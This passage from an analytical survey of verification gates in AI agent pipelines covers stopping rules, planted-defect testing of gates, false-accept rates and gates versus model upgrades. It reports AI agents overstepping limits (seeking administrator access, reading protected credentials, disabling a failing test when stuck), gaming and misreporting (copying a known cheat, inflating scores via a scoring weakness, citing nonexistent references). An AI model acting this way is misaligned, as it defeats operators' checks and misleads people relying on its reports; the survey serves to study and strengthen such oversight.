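The global count also has to survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues read it from the run's permanent record. When they tested a version that kept the count in memory, each restart reset it to zero and the test never finished.

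A pipeline can stop much sooner if it detects when attempts stop making progress. In one set of tests, a loop with a limit of ten attempts also stopped after three consecutive attempts that left the gate's evidence unchanged, so a worker that never made progress used three attempts instead of ten. The measure of progress should come from the gate because a loop that relies on the agent's own assessment may have no accurate signal, as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) warns.

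None of these limits makes an accepted result more reliable. In the example with 45 attempts, one task could go through its gate nine times. If all nine attempts were defective and the verdicts were independent, an α of 1.8% would mean a 15% chance that at least one passed.

### Stopping when the work is done

An agent should stop when the evidence shows that it has finished or that it needs outside help to make progress. Two studies from 2026 examine these cases separately.

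*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a gate that lets an agent finish only with a certificate for its answer. The certificate lists each claim, the recorded evidence for it, and the calculation that connects them. A program checks that the evidence exists, comes from a successful tool call, and concerns the right subject and dates, then repeats the calculation. For the classifier, the certificate could cite 1,524 correct answers out of 2,000, and the program would divide them to get 76.2%. If any check fails, the verdict is "continue". A separate rule decides whether the agent is stuck, since a failed check doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

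The main comparison used 22 invented data tasks, each run three times from a finished state and three times from an unfinished one.

| Who decides when to stop | Stopped too early, of 66 unfinished runs | Carried on needlessly, of 66 finished runs | Completed with support, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller based on an existing agent system | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Model critic that reads the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
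| Certificate gate | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The gate prevented every premature stop without reducing the number of supported completions. It used 0.9 more decision turns and about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller, costing roughly a quarter of a cent. Liu designed both the gate and most of the faults it had to catch, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it handles faults nobody anticipated. On three types of fault absent from the earlier tests, though, the gate stopped too early in none of 18 runs, compared with 6 for the controller. The certificate also depends on a correct contract and an honest record of the evidence.

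### Stopping when the agent is stuck

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Tianyu Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that don't stop soon enough. They introduced faults, such as read-only source files, into 102 solvable programming tasks and recorded 19,371 runs by eight models. For each fault that needed outside help, they defined what an agent had to observe before it could know that it was stuck.

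Agents made those observations in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash found by step 5 that it couldn't change the source folder, but it went on to seek administrator access, read protected credentials and disable the failing test. Every unsafe request detected under these faults came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

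Adding a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents without the tool could already stop honestly by marking the work as unverified. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of its instructions.

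Escalation can also end a run when a retry would have worked. In ten runs with the tool, the agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of these runs, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A pipeline should require a retry for faults that are often temporary before it allows escalation.

Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the escalation tool, so Chen and colleagues added a program that monitored the model's tool results. When these showed that the model was stuck, the program reminded it to consider what work was still possible and offered a partly completed ticket. Escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs. After each accepted escalation, a script removed the fault and let the agent continue, and the share of blocked tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its success on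 tasks without faults barely changed.

The person who receives a ticket also needs to know what the agent has already done. GPT-5.6 Terra, as judge, rated 74.1% of tickets as sufficient to act on. Nearly all identified the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% left out part of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had saved or tested. Terra's own tickets received the highest rating, which may partly reflect self-preference, although the judge wasn't told which model wrote each ticket. A builder can add required fields for the missing details and have the harness fill in the saved files and test results from its log.

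## Measuring the gates and what they cost

How much defective work gets through a gate depends on α, the rate at which it passes defective work, and β, the rate at which it rejects sound work. A pipeline's ordinary records show neither rate. When a gate wrongly passes something, the log records a success and usually nobody complains. To measure the rates, the operator has to test the gate on work of known quality.

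### Planting defects in accepted work

Programmers have used mutation testing since the 1970s to check whether a program's tests detect deliberate errors. To apply it to a gate, the operator makes copies of work the gate has accepted and changes one thing in each copy. Some changes ruin the work and others are harmless. The share of ruined copies that the gate passes estimates α, and the share of harmless copies that it rejects estimates β.

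For the image classifier, the operator could make these changes to run 41:

| Change | Correct verdict | If the gate gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the list of test photographs | Reject | False accept |
| Keep 2,000 lines in the list but blank out every file name | Reject | False accept |
| Attach the metrics file from run 40 | Reject | False accept |
| List the same photographs in a different order | Accept | False reject |
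| Write the accuracy as 0.7620 instead of 0.762 | Accept | False reject |

The operator should label each copy before running the gate. Otherwise, they may assume that the change in a copy that passed was harmless and drop that copy from the count. Doing this for every copy that passes gives an α of zero for any gate, however bad.

The person or program making the changes should also not look at the gate. People who test their own gate tend to plant the defects they had in mind when they wrote it, so the result shows only that they were consistent. Bhardwaj and colleagues guard against this with an automatic test that inspects the code that plants the defects. It fails if that code imports a gate, reads a gate's source, treats a task differently because of its name, or runs another program. They acknowledge that the test can't remove what the programmers remember about their gates.

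### Forty-seven faults, then none, then fourteen

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates in their own catalogue of 69 agent tasks in two ways. For 57 tasks, a program emptied a file or replaced its contents with spaces or filler text. For 10 tasks, five AI agents read the task's stated purpose and an accepted result, but not the gate, and then wrote edits that met the literal requirement but defeated its purpose. One edit kept the required heading in a confidentiality agreement but negated the obligation beneath it. Another split a password into two pieces so that a scan for secrets would miss it.

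The measurements found 47 faults in gates that had passed review and shipped:

- 20 gates accepted defective work.
- 14 still accepted it after a partial repair.
- 11 reported that they could not run when they should have rejected the work.
- 2 rejected sound work.

The total of 47 counts faults, so a gate that needed two repairs may be counted twice. The paper attributes all 47 to vacuity, which means passing when there is nothing to check, but vacuity can't explain the two false rejects.

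The measuring program had serious faults too. At first it handled only one kind of gate and silently skipped the rest, so 24 tasks appeared neither as tested nor as excluded. After the researchers fixed this, the program marked 84 of 233 altered copies "could not run" and dropped them from the calculation. The false-accept rate looked perfect because it excluded the difficult cases.

After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no false accepts among 209 defective copies, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% for α. They then tested the unchanged gates on a new family of defects. These removed a file's content but kept its structure, whereas the earlier defects had destroyed the file. Data files kept every required field but left it empty, documents kept their headings with nothing beneath them, and programs kept functions that did nothing.

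| | Program's changes, after repairs | Agents' edits, after repairs | New family, same gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 57 | 10 | 54 |
| Defective copies passed | 0 of 171 | 0 of 38 | 14 of 60 |
| α, with 95% limits | At most 2.2% | At most 9.2% | 23.3% (14.4% to 35.4%) |
| Harmless copies rejected | 0 of 62 | None tested | 0 of 35 |
| β, with 95% limits | At most 5.8% | Not measured | At most 9.9% |

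Ten of the 14 false accepts were the familiar case in which a rule about every item in a collection passes because the collection has been emptied. Three others occurred because the researchers had fixed the runbook check that accepted headings with no text, but not three similar checks, including those for privacy policies and data-processing terms. The first family of defects couldn't reveal this fault because emptying a file also removes its headings.

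The count of 14 also involved some judgement. At first, 21 of 67 defective copies seemed to have passed. The researchers reviewed all 21 and found that seven had been wrongly labelled defective. For example, one task required tests with no fixed waiting times. Emptying the functions had removed the waiting times, so the gate correctly accepted the result. The researchers don't report a similar review of the 46 copies that the gates rejected, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

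### Why a perfect score can mean so little

The researchers had already used the 209 defects to find and repair the gates' faults. The repaired gates caught all 209, which showed that testing with this set would expose no more faults, but not how the gates would handle other kinds of defect. The jump from 0% to 23.3% is the clearest evidence of this difference. An operator should keep at least one family of defects that nobody has used for repairs, and replace it once somebody has.

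The sample is also smaller than it looks. The 171 copies come from applying three changes to each of 57 tasks, and all three changes wipe out the whole file. A gate that catches one will probably catch the others. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound that Bhardwaj and colleagues use is:

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

With *n* = 171, this gives a bound of 2.2%. Counting each task once gives *n* = 57 and a bound of 6.3%, which is probably closer to the truth.

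By the same formula, a gate has to catch about 380 independent defects without a miss to show that α is below 1%, and about 3,840 to show that it is below 0.1%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* similarly argues that language models' near-perfect benchmark scores can hide rare failures that matter in use. It also finds that these failures follow strong patterns, which is another reason to plant different kinds of defect instead of more of the same kind.

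Bhardwaj and colleagues say the strongest threat to their results is that the same people wrote the tasks, the gates and the program that plants the defects. If those people overlooked a kind of defect, neither the gates nor the tests would cover it. They know of one such case, the self-attested check, in which the party being checked supplies the answer. Neither set of defects could reveal it, because both sets changed the agent's work and this fault is in the harness.

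Measuring β needs as much care as measuring α, because people who write gates seem less likely to notice when a gate is too strict than when it is too lenient. Of six faults the researchers found by hand before building the measuring program, four were false accepts and two were false rejects. The gates' documentation already listed three of the false accepts but neither of the false rejects. Six cases are very few, but the pattern is plausible, since someone writing a rule thinks about what it should catch and may not think of the valid work it will also block.

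### How much of the accepted work is defective

Users of a pipeline see only the work it accepts, so they need to know what share of that work is defective. That share depends on α and β, and on π, the share of submitted work that is defective.

Defective work makes up π of the submissions, and the gate passes a share α of it. Sound work makes up 1 − π, and the gate passes a share 1 − β of that. The yield, the share of all submissions that the gate accepts, is the sum of the two:

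yield = πα + (1 − π)(1 − β)

The defective share of accepted work is the first part divided by the whole:

πα / (πα + (1 − π)(1 − β))

Suppose agents submit 1,000 pieces of work, of which 650 are defective and 350 are sound.

| α | β | Defective pieces accepted | Sound pieces accepted | Yield | Defective share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% | 19% | 321 | 284 | 60% | 53% |
| 23.3% | 5.8% | 151 | 330 | 48% | 31% |
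| 1.8% | 5.8% | 12 | 330 | 34% | 3.4% |

These rates come from different tasks, so the table only illustrates the formula and can't rank real gates. The 49.4% is the share of defective work that TeamBench's verifiers approved, and 19% is roughly the false-reject rate of the worst of its three models. The other rates come from Bhardwaj and colleagues, and the 1.8% and 5.8% are upper bounds. The 65% defective share is an assumption.

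The second and third gates accept the same 330 sound pieces. The yield falls from 48% to 34% only because the third gate rejects another 139 defective pieces, so a lower yield can be an improvement. To tell whether it is, an operator has to know how much of the rejected work was sound.

Even with the same gate, the defective share of accepted work changes with the share of submissions that are defective. If only 10% of submissions were defective, the second gate would accept 87% of all submissions, and 2.7% of the accepted work would be defective. An operator can estimate π by having someone check a random sample of submissions, including ones the gate rejects.

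### Sound work that never gets through

A gate can raise the accuracy of the accepted work without correcting anything. Suppose a system extracts 100 records from documents and gets 80 right. A gate then withholds 15 of the wrong records and 5 of the right ones. Accuracy among the remaining 80 rises to 94%, but the user now has 75 correct records instead of 80.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, found this pattern in a benchmark of six methods for making a model's output more reliable. Voting among several answers and asking the model to correct itself both withheld doubtful records but did not recover the correct values. Programmed checks did better than paid models. The first extraction step limited the whole pipeline's yield, because later checks couldn't restore what it had missed. The article recommends improving that step before adding more checks,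 and replacing generated values with lookups where possible. In the classifier's report, a lookup would copy the accuracy from the log, so a judge would have nothing to correct.

Withholding a record is still useful if a person can deal with it, or if a wrong record does more harm than a missing one. But anyone who reports 94% accuracy for a pipeline should also report that it returned 80 of 100 records.

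Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety, which means blocking invalid progress, from liveness, which means letting valid work finish. LoopSkill, which ties every report and review to an exact version of the code, let through none of its 12 wrong patches and none of its 7 correct ones. If an unfinished approval counts as a rejection, α was 0% and β was 100%. Operators should therefore always publish β with α.

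Most of the failures had little to do with the quality of the code. In eight runs, the report was faulty or misidentified the work, and in six, the system failed to start properly or to register an agent's identity. Three runs got stuck while recovering from an uncertain delivery, and two broke a startup or access rule. Zhao and colleagues blame a design that made the language model copy long identifiers and choose between similar fields. They recommend measuring how many runs reach each stage so that operators can see where sound work gets stuck.

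### False alarms when defects are rare

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a pipeline where agents may propose that a task is complete but only a read-only verifier can accept it. Nguyen and Tran also tested a second, rule-based verifier whose verdicts had no effect on the work. Of 2,044 cases, it classified 1,526 as safe and flagged 518 as blocked or risky. None of the "safe" verdicts were wrong, but only 2 of the 518 flags were right.

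Nguyen and Tran sensibly kept this verifier advisory. If the other 516 cases were all sound, a binding version would have rejected about a quarter of the sound work.

The 2-in-518 figure may understate how often the flags were right. Only 1,548 of the 2,044 cases had a final outcome to compare with the verdict, so up to 496 of the 518 flags may concern cases without one. If 496 do, 2 of the remaining 22 flags were right, or 9%. No outside reviewer checked the outcomes.

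Even a good verifier will raise mostly false alarms when defects are very rare. With only 2 known defects in 2,044 cases, a verifier that caught both and wrongly flagged just 5% of the sound work would raise about 104 flags, and fewer than 2% of them would be right. The perfect record of the "safe" verdicts is also weak evidence, because there were only two defects to miss. An operator who wants to know whether such a verifier works should plant defects in the test instead of waiting for real ones.

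A gate can be useful even when only a small share of its flags are correct. If each flag takes a reviewer ten seconds and a missed defect would be very expensive, 100 false alarms may be acceptable. But people who review many false alarms may start approving without looking.

### Verdicts and tasks missing from the count

Nguyen and Tran's main verifier recorded 1,800 verdicts, of which 99.5% were successes, but nearly all of the verdicts came from tests and other non-production activity. The 17 production verdicts were 9 successes and 8 blocks. Nguyen and Tran warn against reading the 99.5% as a task completion rate, partly because one task can produce several verdicts. Only 11 of the 69 production tasks had a recorded verdict, although these included all 4 that the system marked as complete. Operators should separate real work from tests and report how many tasks reached the gate.

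Missing verdicts can also count as passes by accident. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". A gate that doesn't run could therefore let code through. The check has to report a failure when evidence is missing, and the operator should count skipped checks separately.

They can also distort a comparison between a team and a single agent. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed TeamBench results for six models on 28 tasks. Under the default grading, full teams passed 35.4% of the time and single agents with the full specification passed 15.9%. Most of the gap arose because single agents often omitted the sign-off that the grader expected from a verifier. When runs that lacked only this sign-off were counted as passes, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant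 (*p* = 0.18).

Sometimes an agent fails a gate because its setup kept it from doing the task. When Bhardwaj and colleagues compared agents from several companies, one seemed to fail every task after the maximum of four attempts. They discovered that their own settings had stopped it from writing files, and that it had been working in a different folder from the one the gate read. After they fixed this, all four agents in the final comparison passed all four tasks on the first attempt. A log of attempts should therefore record whether the agent could change the files the gate checks.

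### Counting time and money

The cost of a gated pipeline includes every role's model calls, on rejected attempts as well as accepted ones, plus computing time, reviewers' time, and the value of sound work that the gate rejects. Cost per accepted result is a better measure than cost per attempt, because a gate that rejects a lot of work can make each attempt look cheap.

Published figures from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare whole teams with single agents. At the low end, TeamBench's full teams made two to three times as many model calls as a single agent, and at the high end, Anthropic's three-agent harness cost more than 20 times as much. These figures include planning and communication as well as checking, so they don't isolate the cost of a gate. A programmed gate can be very cheap. Liu's certificate gate cost roughly a quarter of a cent per run.

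Few of the gate studies directly measured the tokens, time or money that gates use. Nguyen and Tran did not consistently record tokens or time, and Zhao and colleagues had no complete record of tokens or spending. Comparisons of accuracy also need the same computing budget on both sides. As *Global Coherence* points out, the TeamBench conditions change the team's structure and its computing budget together, so they can't show which change made the difference.

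Operators should publish token counts as well as dollar costs, because prices depend on the contract. InfoQ reports that Walmart Global Tech cut the monthly cost of a multi-agent forecasting system from over $100,000 to $10,000 by moving from reserved capacity to pay-as-you-go pricing.

A gate can also save money by stopping a bad run before it starts. In *Nidus*, an agent designing a chip repeatedly skipped the checks required before synthesis, the step that turns the design into a circuit. Each failed synthesis wasted $100 to $150 of cloud computing. The system now blocks synthesis unless the earlier checks have left evidence.

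To decide whether a gate is worth its cost, let *L* be the harm from accepting a defective result, *V* the value of a sound one, and *g* the cost of running the gate once. If the pipeline drops rejected work instead of retrying it, the gate pays for itself when:

π(1 − α)*L* > (1 − π)β*V* + *g*

The left side is the harm the gate prevents. The right side is the value of the sound work it rejects plus the cost of running it. Suppose the gate with an α of 23.3% and a β of 5.8% costs 10 cents per check, and a sound result is worth $5. If 65% of submissions are defective, the gate is worthwhile when a defective result does more than about 40 cents of harm. If only 2% are defective, the harm has to exceed about $25. The cost of a gate therefore matters most when the executor is already reliable and defective results do little harm.

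Limits on time and spending need testing too. Bhardwaj and colleagues had declared a time limit for all 69 of their tasks, but the software checked it only before each attempt, so one task with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300. The limits were also unrealistic. In 65 tasks, the limit was 60 seconds for ten attempts, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed because the test worker finished in 0.4 seconds. They now allow 90 seconds per attempt and enforce the limit while the agent is working. They suggest asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

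### Figures an operator should publish

1. **Submissions and verdicts.** Give the numbers accepted, rejected, skipped and left without a verdict, and keep real work separate from tests.
2. **False accepts and false rejects.** Give α and β with the number of trials behind each and the upper bound, and say who planted the defects.
3. **Results on new defects.** Report α for a family of defects that nobody used to repair the gate, measured before any further repairs.
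4. **Defects in accepted work.** Have someone outside the team check a random sample of accepted results, and report the share that is defective.
5. **Yield and lost work.** Report the share of submissions accepted, and estimate from a sample of rejections how much sound work the gate turned back.
6. **Attempts.** State the retry budget and how many attempts accepted results needed, since each retry gives defective work another chance to pass.
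7. **Cost per accepted result.** Include tokens, money, elapsed time and reviewers' minutes, and count the rejected attempts. If a provider doesn't report token use, mark it as unknown, not zero.

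## Do gates reduce hallucinated claims more than a better model?

An operator who has measured a pipeline this way still has to decide whether to spend money on a gate or on a better model. In EviBound's abstract, Chen calls research integrity an "architectural property" that comes from gates rather than model scale. Elsewhere Chen is more cautious, limiting the finding to one benchmark and writing that trustworthy research "may require" more than scaling.

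### EviBound's experiment

Chen ran eight small machine-learning tasks, each two to eight minutes long, once through each of three systems. All three systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The first had prompts that told its agents to reflect on their work and criticise it, but no gates. The second added a verification gate, and the third, EviBound, had both an approval gate and a verification gate. The second and third could also retry after a failure.

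| | Prompts only | Verification gate only | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tasks that passed verification | 0 | 5 or 6 | 7 |
| Tasks stopped at the approval gate | No gate | No gate | 1 |
| Hallucination rate, as Chen counts it | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Running time | 24 minutes | 28 minutes | 26 minutes |

The 8.3% increase in running time that Chen reports is the two-minute difference between the first system and the third. A separate breakdown by phase puts execution at 40% of EviBound's time (about 10 minutes) and approval, verification and retries at 55% (about 14 minutes). The increase and the breakdown can both be right only if the tasks themselves ran more than twice as fast with gates as without them, which Chen doesn't explain.

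A more basic gap is that the experiment used only one model. Chen reasons that because the first and third systems share a model, the difference between them must come from the gates. This is a fair argument that architecture matters, but it doesn't show how many unsupported claims a better model would have made. Measuring that would require running at least one of the systems on a second model. Chen lists the single model as a limitation. The planning team ran on four models in other tests, but the gates ran on only one.

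### What counted as a hallucination

Chen counts a hallucination when a system marks a task as a verified success but a lookup in MLflow doesn't find the evidence. The prompt-only system wasn't required to log anything to MLflow or write an evidence contract. If one of its agents had trained the image classifier, measured 76.2% and reported that result truthfully, but not logged the run, the report would still count as a hallucination. The 100% hallucination rate therefore shows that agents seldom produce records nobody requires, and we can't tell from it how many of the eight claims were false.

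The 25% is too high for a different reason. It counts two tasks that the verification gate rejected: the model with eight promised metrics and the pipeline whose contract contained a placeholder. Neither became a verified success or reached a report, so by Chen's definition the system with only a verification gate released no hallucinated claims, the same as EviBound.

The approval gate may have increased the number of tasks finished. EviBound finished seven. For the verification-only system, Chen's summary lists five verified tasks, two failures and one crash, but the task-by-task results show six verified tasks and no crash. Either gap is far too small to rule out chance.

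The task descriptions also differ between parts of the paper. CLIP, in the table below, is a model that matches images with text.

| Task | Experimental design | Results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| T01 | Set up access to Hugging Face and download a model | Hugging Face setup | Extract attention maps from CLIP |
| T03 | Load a set of photographs | Train on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | Recover from an import error |
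| T04 | Train CLIP | Generate synthetic data | Validate a data path |
| T09 | Run a pipeline from start to finish | ReAct agent | Check evidence through MLflow |

Some of these could be the same task under different names, but loading photographs and training on handwritten digits are different tasks. For T01, the appendix gives a minimum of 5 files for the verification-only system and a typical count of 120 for EviBound, so the two systems may not have faced the same check. Chen promises to release the code and run identifiers on publication, which would let others find out whether the tasks and checks matched.

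### Whether one run is enough

Even if the scoring were sound, eight tasks per system is a very small sample. Zero hallucinations in eight tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 32% (the 95% Wilson bound). A difference between two in eight and none in eight would often arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.47). The result would have to be at least five against none to reach the usual 5% threshold. Eight against none passes easily, so the problem with that comparison is the scoring, not chance.

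Chen defends the single runs on three grounds: a run identifier either exists or doesn't, MLflow gives the same answer every time, and a fall from 100% to 0% is too large to need statistics. Chen compares this to parachutes, which don't need repeated trials to show that they save skydivers. Chen adds that a panel of four reviewers agreed.

Part of this defence still holds. The verification gate is a program, so if it is written to reject any claim without both a finished run and the listed files, it will do so however many times the claim is submitted. That follows from the code and doesn't really need an experiment.

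The agents, however, may behave differently on each run. In the pipeline task, the agent under the verification-only system did not attach its output, but it might have done so on a second run. Only repeated runs can estimate how often agents submit unsupported work, or how often an approval gate gets a bad contract fixed. The parachute comparison also assumes that everyone knows what happens without a parachute. Here the rate without gates still had to be measured, and the scoring rule had nearly determined it in advance.

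### Five research systems on one model

Better evidence that architecture matters comes from *ScientistOne*, published in May 2026. Rui Meng and colleagues at Google built a system, also called ScientistOne, that reads the literature on a problem, searches for a solution and writes a paper. It checks claims at several points during the writing:

1. **Conceive.** A model drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to its evidence, such as a line in a log or an entry in a score file.
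2. **Ground.** A program confirms that the tagged evidence exists and that the reported score matches the best recorded run.
3. **Critic.** A model looks for contradictions, exaggeration and missing comparisons.
4. **Resolve.** A model rewrites or drops the claims that failed. The system goes through Ground, Critic and Resolve up to twice, and aborts if too few claims have support.
5. **Compose.** A model writes the paper from the checked outline, one section at a time.
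6. **Claim Verifier.** The system checks the finished draft again, since rewording can introduce new errors. It compares numbers and methods with the logs, and a model judges whether each cited paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it.

A last pass corrects or removes the claims that failed, and only a draft with no blocking faults becomes the final paper. This verification gate is stricter than EviBound's because it compares the evidence with the sentences a reader will see. It would catch a paper that reports 94.3% when the log has 76.2%.

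Meng and colleagues then audited 75 papers. Five systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as copying data between cloud providers at the lowest cost. The researchers reran the submitted code, looked for broken task rules, searched databases for every reference, and compared the described method with the code. The rerun check covers 12 papers per system because the scores for one problem depend on the hardware.

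| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | References that don't exist | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9.5%) | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (20.9%) | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (1.5%) | 3 of 15 |
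| Sakana AI-Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

With the same model, the share of invented references ranged from zero to more than a fifth, depending on the architecture. This is clearer evidence of architecture's effect than anything in EviBound's experiment.

The cause, though, seems to be retrieval more than checking. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher let the model write references from memory. Sakana's system took its references from database results and also had zero invented references, although it had no mechanism for tying the numbers in a paper to its logs. Meng and colleagues attribute their own zero to the first stage of their system, where every reference starts as a database query. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references were the same wrong title, copied into three papers from a hand-written file that came with the software. A builder worried about citations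 should probably start by having the system look them up, and use the gate as a second safeguard.

Reported scores are better evidence for a gate. In four of the seven Sakana papers whose scores didn't reproduce, the writing model had used a number from a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39, but the selected solution had scored 22.79. ScientistOne's Ground stage makes the comparison that would have caught this. But DeepScientist got 11 of 12 scores right, which is statistically indistinguishable from 12 of 12. Some failures also weren't false claims, such as the several AutoResearchClaw programs that crashed in the audit because helper files were missing.

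### What the audit leaves uncertain

ScientistOne's own gate, the Claim Verifier, did not catch every false claim. It passed a ScientistOne paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, when the submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a model. This is the one mismatch in the last column of the table.

ScientistOne's count of zero rule violations is also too low. On a problem about arranging tables, one of its solutions inflated its score by reordering the columns differently for different groups of rows. AI-Researcher's single violation exploited the same weakness in the scoring program. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ScientistOne's code contains the trick, but only one of the five model judges flagged it, and counting a violation required a majority. DeepScientist also avoided a violation because only two judges flagged it.

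The builders of the winning system also designed the audit and adapted the four competitors to the benchmark. They report that they had to rewrite much of the instruction text for Sakana's system, and they advise leaving that system out of comparisons on broken rules and on methods. They manually reviewed the failures that the first three checks flagged, but did not systematically look for failures that the audit had missed. The reference check only establishes that a cited work exists, so a citation to a real paper would pass even if the paper never made the claim attributed to it.

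Most importantly, the gate is only one of dozens of differences between the five systems. Isolating its effect would require running ScientistOne with the Claim Verifier switched off and auditing the resulting papers. None of the scaling experiments in the appendices removes the Claim Verifier. They vary the number of search branches, the number of rounds and the evaluations allowed per solution, and they measure solution quality.

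In those experiments, the share of candidate solutions to the table-arranging problem flagged for gaming the score rose from about 0% with a limit of 100 evaluations to about 50% with 200 and 70% with 500. Each figure comes from a single search. If the pattern holds, giving the same model more attempts can produce more dishonest work, so a builder who buys extra computing instead of adding a gate should be careful about how the system uses it.

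### How much models changed by themselves

The evidence on whether better models hallucinate less is patchy, and most of it comes from OpenAI's tests of its own products. In 2025, newer models didn't always hallucinate less. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* says that o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses on PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, three times the rate of the older o1. Aigazine gives figures for later models from a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Across the same three models, the share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%.

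The gains reported in 2026 are larger. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a hallucination rate of 4.2% for that model, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the published rate for GPT-6 Astra changed to 2% after launch and later returned to 4.2%.

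The launch page doesn't describe what this benchmark contains, but it states elsewhere that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. Since 12.2 is about three times 4.2, that claim may well be based on the same benchmark. That would make the result more relevant to pipelines, because overstating what one can do is more like reporting unfinished work as done than like getting a date wrong.

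These figures can't be read as one trend line because they measure different things on different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because the graders and datasets change.

Independent tests of false completion reports, including the overclaiming study, show wide differences between models, but they don't follow one line of models over time. Vaid's experiments with the faulty test show a more striking difference. The gate was the same for every model and rewarded cheating. Most agents copied an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the fault instead. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the view that honesty comes only from architecture.

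### The GPT-6.1 Terra figures

*Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) contains the largest reported drop in factual errors. Blake reports that 16.7% of responses from GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released on October 26, 2026, contained factual errors in the company's internal tests at low reasoning effort, down from 53.6%. Blake treats 16.7% as the minimum error rate businesses will see in use.

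That reading is probably backwards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents the model, the successor to GPT-5.6 Terra, as a significant step up on factuality. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section under hallucinations on cases that users had flagged. If the two percentages come from cases of that kind, OpenAI was testing on conversations where something had already gone wrong, and error rates in ordinary use should be lower. OpenAI also builds its safety benchmarks from hard cases, and says they don't represent average traffic.

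Choosing such cases can also exaggerate the improvement, because some of the original errors will have been due to chance and even the old model would do somewhat better on a second try. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 53.6% to 16.7%, but it makes the ratio a poor guide to how much a builder would gain by upgrading.

### Size, training and reasoning effort

A "better model" may be a larger one, a better-trained one, or the same one with more time to reason. Chen's claim is about scale, so it could be true even if training had greatly reduced hallucination.

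Companies rarely publish the size of their models, so price tiers serve as a rough substitute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists Sol as the flagship, Terra as the cheaper option, and Luna as the fastest and most economical. Sol and Luna therefore differ mostly in size, while GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra differ mostly in generation. The newer Terra costs half as much as the older one through the API. Companies cut prices for many reasons, but it would be surprising if the newer model were much larger, so its gains in factuality more likely came from training than from size.

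Whether a larger model hallucinates less may depend on whether it answers from memory or from a text it is given. The small o4-mini did badly on PersonQA, which tests what a model remembers about people. Small models can do very well when they have the source text. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reported in late 2025 that a model with 32 billion parameters had a hallucination rate of 0.6% on a summarising test, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. An agent reporting on its own run also has a source text, provided that the harness shows it the log. Scale may therefore matter less for pipelines than for chatbots, as Chen supposes, though the reason would be access to the log rather than gates.

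Reasoning effort is the hardest of the three to isolate. OpenAI lists each model's best score at any level of effort, so part of the gap between Sol and Astra could come from different settings. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage in which web retrieval and extended reasoning together reduced hallucination to 8.6%, but that figure doesn't separate their effects. In the same study, a single instruction to flag uncertainty cut hallucinations by 26.9%. More reasoning doesn't always reduce false completion, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking's results on the customer-service benchmark showed.

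### How the two effects combine

The formula for the defective share of accepted work suggests why "gates or models?" has no general answer. Divide the defective work that a gate accepts by the sound work that it accepts, and the result splits into two factors:

defective : sound = π / (1 − π) × α / (1 − β)

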